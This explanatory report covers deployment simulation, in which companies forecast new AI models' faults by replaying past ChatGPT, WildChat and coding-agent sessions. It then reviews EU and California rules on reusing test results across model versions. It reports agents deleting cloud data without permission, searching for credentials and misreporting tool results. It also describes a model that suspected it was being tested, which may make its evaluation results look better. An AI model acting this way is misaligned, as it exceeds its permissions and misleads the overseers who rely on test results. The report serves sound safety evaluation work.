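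A separate test on coding agents took about 120,000 Codex sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4 and simulated how GPT-5.5 would have continued them. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and letting an unreleased model make them for real could delete files or leak data, so another model made up the tools' responses.

At first the inventions were unconvincing. The researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator more to work with:

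- the original session, so that a repeated call could get the same response
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, in which it could run some commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected if it couldn't tell the difference.

That score measures how realistic the sessions looked to one model, and realistic sessions can still give inaccurate fault rates. The researchers also checked the rates by having GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions, and OpenAI says the resulting rates roughly matched the real ones. But the study didn't compare the forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what GPT-5.5 later did.

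OpenAI has repeated the exercise in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour than for GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. This is the best evidence so far that the method can forecast agents' faults, but it was not purely a forecast from an older model, because some of the sessions used in the simulation came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

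OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. Astra may have done better partly because it suspected it was being tested. Its reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. The reduction in serious flags was about as large when OpenAI excluded sessions where either model showed such signs. This is somewhat reassuring, but models may not always state their suspicions.

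The simulated sessions have also become easier to tell from real ones. The judge mistook them for real sessions 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for both, so the change may be due more to a better judge than to a worse simulation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the coding results are a signal about internal risk but don't directly measure safety outside the company, because customers use the models differently. The two later cards repeat this warning. If OpenAI won't apply results from its employees' coding sessions directly to its customers, a bank has even less reason to apply forecasts made from ChatGPT conversations directly to its payment system.

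The ChatGPT forecasts have been checked less since GPT-5.4. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, saying that the method was experimental and its biases were sometimes significant. It later judged that a fair check of those forecasts wasn't feasible because it had changed the simulation so much, and promised to prioritize such checks in future. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the move towards measuring faults in real traffic but complained that many of the measurements couldn't be compared with those in earlier cards.

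The same system card reported no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier version of the simulation almost missed this fault in GPT-5.4, so the same result from that version would have been weak evidence. The result is stronger evidence if OpenAI has fixed what caused the problem in the simulation. When GPT-5.5 redid its own conversations in the newer simulation, the median error was 1.5-fold, but several errors were too large to be due to chance.

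### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024. About two-thirds of those in OpenAI's sample have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

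Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would have more of a given fault, while guessing would be right in 50%. This is useful for deciding what to investigate but would be a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

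*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts for five models were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also calculator-hacked about as often on the WildChat conversations as it had in ChatGPT, even though the conversations were two to three years old. But the researchers ran the model in OpenAI's own set-up, which imitates the full product. An outsider would have to use the API, where the audits described earlier often found different behaviour.

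Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for the faults most relevant to integrated systems. Sheahan and Carroll associate six categories of fault with agents, including misreporting tool results and claiming to work in the background, and report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the others. This must be a different measure from the averages above, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6-fold. The direction of the result is still plausible, since people in 2023 rarely asked ChatGPT to carry out long tasks with tools.

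Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which helps to distinguish lies from mistakes. When the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and the error for hidden uncertainty roughly tripled.

The same method can compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies through their APIs, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag answers as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.97. Both rankings might reflect a general tendency to misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that ordinary failures, such as making things up, could account for much of Petri's overall score, in which case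 the correlation would be weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour.

The WildChat results suggest that a hospital should use its own past conversations if it can. The forecasts were better when the old conversations resembled the new ones, and a hospital's requests from last month resemble its new requests more closely than any public collection does. Before switching models, the hospital could replay a sample with its own system prompt and compare the old and new models' answers. It would have to keep the new model from changing real patient records, so it would need to imitate its tools, a problem OpenAI also faced.

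### Have other laboratories repeated it?

No other laboratory appears to have published a full replication, with forecasts made before a release and checked afterwards. The closest equivalent is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Code*, a third-party summary of part of that card, Anthropic took real internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session just before the destructive action and let Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 continue from there. Another model then judged whether they also acted destructively.

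This tests whether a new model repeats known mistakes in the situations that led to them. It can't estimate how often the mistakes will happen in normal use, because Anthropic chose sessions that had gone wrong. The accuracy figures for deployment simulation therefore all come from one company's study of its own models and may not hold for Claude or Gemini.

### Faults too rare to forecast

A simulation can find a fault only if one of the sampled conversations triggers it. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. By the formula for rare faults given earlier, a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a million simulated ones.

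The limit is higher for new kinds of fault. In about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed their audit would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times. If so, they could rule out only new faults more frequent than about once in 35,000 conversations. A fault just below that threshold would still occur almost 3,000 times a day in a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

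Larger samples would help forecast rare faults, and so would choosing riskier conversations and correcting for that selection afterwards. Neither method would reveal a fault that depends on a tool the old model never had, such as a bank's first tool for releasing payments.

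## Rules on when test results for one version count for another

A forecast based on an older model can be badly wrong about a particular fault, but a provider still has to decide before each release how much of its earlier testing counts. The European Union and California have rules on this, but they mainly concern catastrophic risks, so they don't always help a bank or hospital worried about everyday faults.

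The EU's rules are more detailed. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out measures that companies can adopt to show that they meet these duties. Companies that sign the voluntary code must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

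The chapter seems unchanged since July 2025. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers only one of the chapter's ten commitments but describes the same measures. The Commission has enforced the underlying duties, including through fines, since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

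### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code lets a provider do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies, unless it was on the market before the code was published. In either case, the provider must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

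The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. After looking for risks, the provider doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The provider may ignore negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or available tools that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

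The provider judges each risk separately, so a model can count as similar for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. The provider must also allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

If a model qualifies, the provider does not need to have independent outside evaluators test it before release, give outside researchers free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its risk report. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates that the code requires for its most capable models. But the provider still has to identify the model's risks, explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies, and report serious incidents. The exemptions do not mention the provider's own evaluations.

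An earlier draft seems to have used the term "safely derived" models. The research organisation METR publishes a template for company safety frameworks, and its version for the third draft had the heading "Safely derived models". The August 2025 version used "Similarly safe or safer models" instead (METR, 2025). The old term suggests that the new model must descend from the reference model, but the final conditions don't require a shared base. The reference model can even come from another company if the provider has its weights and enough other information about it.

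The reference model can also lose its status, for example after new evidence of danger. The provider then has six months, longer than GPT-5.3 Chat was available in the API, to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

### Why a weaker model can count as safer

The benchmark condition treats lower scores as a sign of safety. This makes sense for biological weapons, because a model that knows less biology can probably give an attacker less help. But a model that knows less medicine will probably give a hospital wrong drug doses more often.

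*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a hypothetical company that releases Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, then Sonnet could qualify as similarly safe or safer. That inference would be reasonable for the risk of cyberattacks, but a clinic that chose the cheaper model for medical advice could learn little from the Opus results, as in the study of medical answers in Hausa.

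The conditions might also miss a fault that has little to do with capability. If the code had applied to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, with the previous GPT-4o as the reference model, the update might well have met them. Scores on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities would probably have changed little. The third condition covers only differences the provider knows about, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI could also have decided that its testers' doubts had no bearing on any systemic risk.

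Better forecasting would make the third condition harder to meet in practice. Once a provider has a forecast like OpenAI's, which covered GPT-5.4's misreporting of tool results, it can no longer claim to be unaware of any difference in the model's tendencies. It would still have to decide whether the difference affects a systemic risk.

The code lets evidence of risk carry over between models more easily than evidence of safety. A serious incident or near miss can oblige a provider to revise its risk assessment even if it involved a different model, as long as the two have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and available tools. The other model doesn't have to meet the conditions for a reference model. This seems right, because one failure can reveal a fault that a clean record would not have ruled out.

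### Tools, prompts and users

The code covers tools more fully than its similarity conditions suggest. A provider must update its risk report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further post-training, access to additional tools, more computing power while the model answers, and changes in how other systems use the model. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

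Providers also have to evaluate the model with scaffolds and tools like those it will be used with. This fits the experimental evidence that tools can change a model's behaviour. The code also calls for evaluators to show that their results are informative about behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. This is close to what Pearl and Bareinboim recommend, although the code has no formal method for deciding which differences matter.

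However, a provider can only take account of the integrations it knows about. It must keep a description of how its model fits into other systems "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". OpenAI knows ChatGPT's system prompt, which the code requires it to include in its risk report, but it may know very little about a bank's system prompt or what the bank's payment tool can do.

Monitoring has the same limitation. The code requires providers to monitor their models in their own products. It doesn't explicitly require monitoring in other companies' products, although it asks providers to make it easier for those companies to report serious incidents. Much of a provider's evidence from everyday use will therefore come from its own chatbot and coding tools, even when it is assessing a model that hospitals also use.

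A hospital won't usually see the full risk report, which goes to the AI Office. The AI Act separately requires providers to give documentation to companies that build on their models. The European Commission's list of what this documentation must contain includes the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, and the type and origin of its training and testing data, but not the results of safety tests. The hospital may therefore have no way to check whether those tests were run on the snapshot it uses.

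### When fine-tuning makes someone else the provider

EU law defines "the same model" much more broadly than a hospital would. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the provider later develops from that run is still the same model. A chat variant and a coding variant with a shared base therefore count as one model, even if post-training has given them different faults.

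This rule prevents a provider from escaping its duties by renaming a model. It doesn't imply that a test of one variant is valid for another. The code accounts for this by treating variants as versions of one model in most of its rules, but calling for a comparison of individual versions to decide whether one is similarly safe.

When another company modifies the model, that company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for the computing power used in the modification is one third of that used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one third of 10²⁵ operations.

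Almost no bank would reach this threshold. The Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to a model's size multiplied by the number of training examples, so if the size doesn't change, a third of the compute allows for roughly a third as much data. Suppose the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and a bank trains it further on a million letters of 500 tokens each, going through them all ten times. The bank would use 5 billion tokens, which is 0.05% of the original amount and less than one six-hundredth of the threshold.

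Fine-tuning with less than a third of the original compute can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. The fine-tuning on risky financial advice described earlier, which made a model misaligned, almost certainly used far less than that. The one-third threshold therefore can't be used to tell whether the original model's test results still apply.

The Commission argues that changes above the threshold will probably be significant, and that the original provider can't reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk. It doesn't claim that smaller changes are harmless. Its FAQ adds that most developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. This is reasonable, since a bank that became the provider of a model with systemic risk would also take on duties designed for companies like OpenAI. But for smaller changes, these rules leave a gap between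 what the original provider tested and what the bank runs.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission may change the one-third threshold. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines of this kind to 2026 instead, and doesn't mention any change to the threshold.

The AI Act also has rules for complete systems, which are closer to what a hospital needs. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a company that modifies a system or uses it in a new field may become its provider if the change makes the system high-risk. Unlike the compute threshold, this test depends on what the system is for.

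But the main rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Mayer Brown reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. If it does, systems that run on hosted models may not stay exempt for long, because providers keep retiring those models.

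### Modified models and incident reports in California

California leaves more of the decision to developers. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

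This flexibility lets a developer set its threshold by measured behaviour, which would catch changes that a compute threshold misses. But the developer could also choose a criterion that few of its updates would meet, and two companies could treat the same kind of update differently. Outsiders can at least read the criterion and complain if it looks too lenient.

A bank that fine-tunes a rented model would almost certainly not count as a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. As in the EU, the bank's changes could greatly affect the system without creating any duty to publish new test results.

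A hospital can judge whether an incident is relevant to its own system only if it knows which version and configuration failed. The table compares the information the EU code calls for in companies' incident reports with the minimum contents of California's reporting system.

| Information | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Start and end dates | Date of the incident |
| What happened | Harm, victims and chain of events | Short description, and why the incident qualifies |
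| Model | The model involved | Not listed |
| Exact version | Implied by the code's definition of "model" | Not listed |
| Prompts and other inputs | Inputs that contributed to the harmful output | Not listed |
| Tools and scaffold | No separate item, but the causes may include them | Not listed |
| Use inside the developer | No separate item | Whether the incident involved internal use |

The EU report is much better for tracing a fault to a layer because it requires a root-cause analysis. The analysis should cover any safeguards that failed, although the company can leave it out of its first report. The definition of "model" refers to the relevant version or versions, so a company should probably identify the snapshot. Still, an explicit requirement to list the snapshot, system prompt, tools and settings would be clearer.

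California's list is a minimum, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could presumably ask for more. But the law covers only extreme incidents, including deaths or injuries after a loss of control, and catastrophic harm involving more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. A wrong drug dose from a hospital chatbot would not normally qualify. The law also exempts these reports from California's public records act, so another hospital couldn't get them through a records request.

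### The case for reusing results

Testing would be difficult to fit into the release schedule without some reuse of old results. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. The five chat-latest snapshots mentioned earlier came out within about 110 working days, and evaluating them one after another, at 20 days each, would have taken 100 working days. Providers can run evaluations in parallel or start them before a model is finished, but they would still need more staff and computing power.

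Retesting everything could also delay fixes for known faults. If OpenAI had had to test for another 20 business days before fixing GPT-6 Sol's image-encoding bug, a hospital could have spent those four weeks using a model that misread its images.

The code is meant to avoid this by letting providers keep earlier assessments that are still appropriate and run lighter tests between full ones. *EU AI Act*, the AI company Hugging Face's comments on the third draft, supported this approach and welcomed the effort to avoid duplicating work for derived models.

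Reusing test results can work well when two versions share the same model. Anthropic used its alignment results for Claude Mythos 5 to judge Fable 5, which is the same model with different safeguards. Testing Mythos 5 was also the cautious choice because it has fewer safeguards, and Fable 5's filters could hide bad behaviour. But the reused results only cover faults in the shared model, so they would not have revealed the extra false alarms from Fable 5's new classifier.

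The EU's similarity conditions don't explicitly cover whether the users are the same. OpenAI was more careful about this, warning against applying results from its employees' simulated coding sessions directly to customers.

A fix can cause new faults, so a provider that reuses old results should still run some tests. If it changes only a filter, it can reasonably keep its earlier results on what the model knows, but it should test again for wrongly blocked requests. If it changes post-training, it has much more reason to repeat tests of flattery, refusals and tool use, even if the base model is the same.

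Medical regulation offers another way to limit retesting. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The plan describes the updates the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. The manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application if it follows the plan.

For example, the maker of an X-ray tool might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and to release an update only if the tool misses no more fractures than before. The regulator would have agreed to this test before seeing the new version, which makes it harder for the maker to choose a lenient test afterwards. The approach is less suited to a tool built on a hosted general-purpose model, because the maker can plan its own updates but can't describe in advance what OpenAI or Anthropic will change in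 the model.
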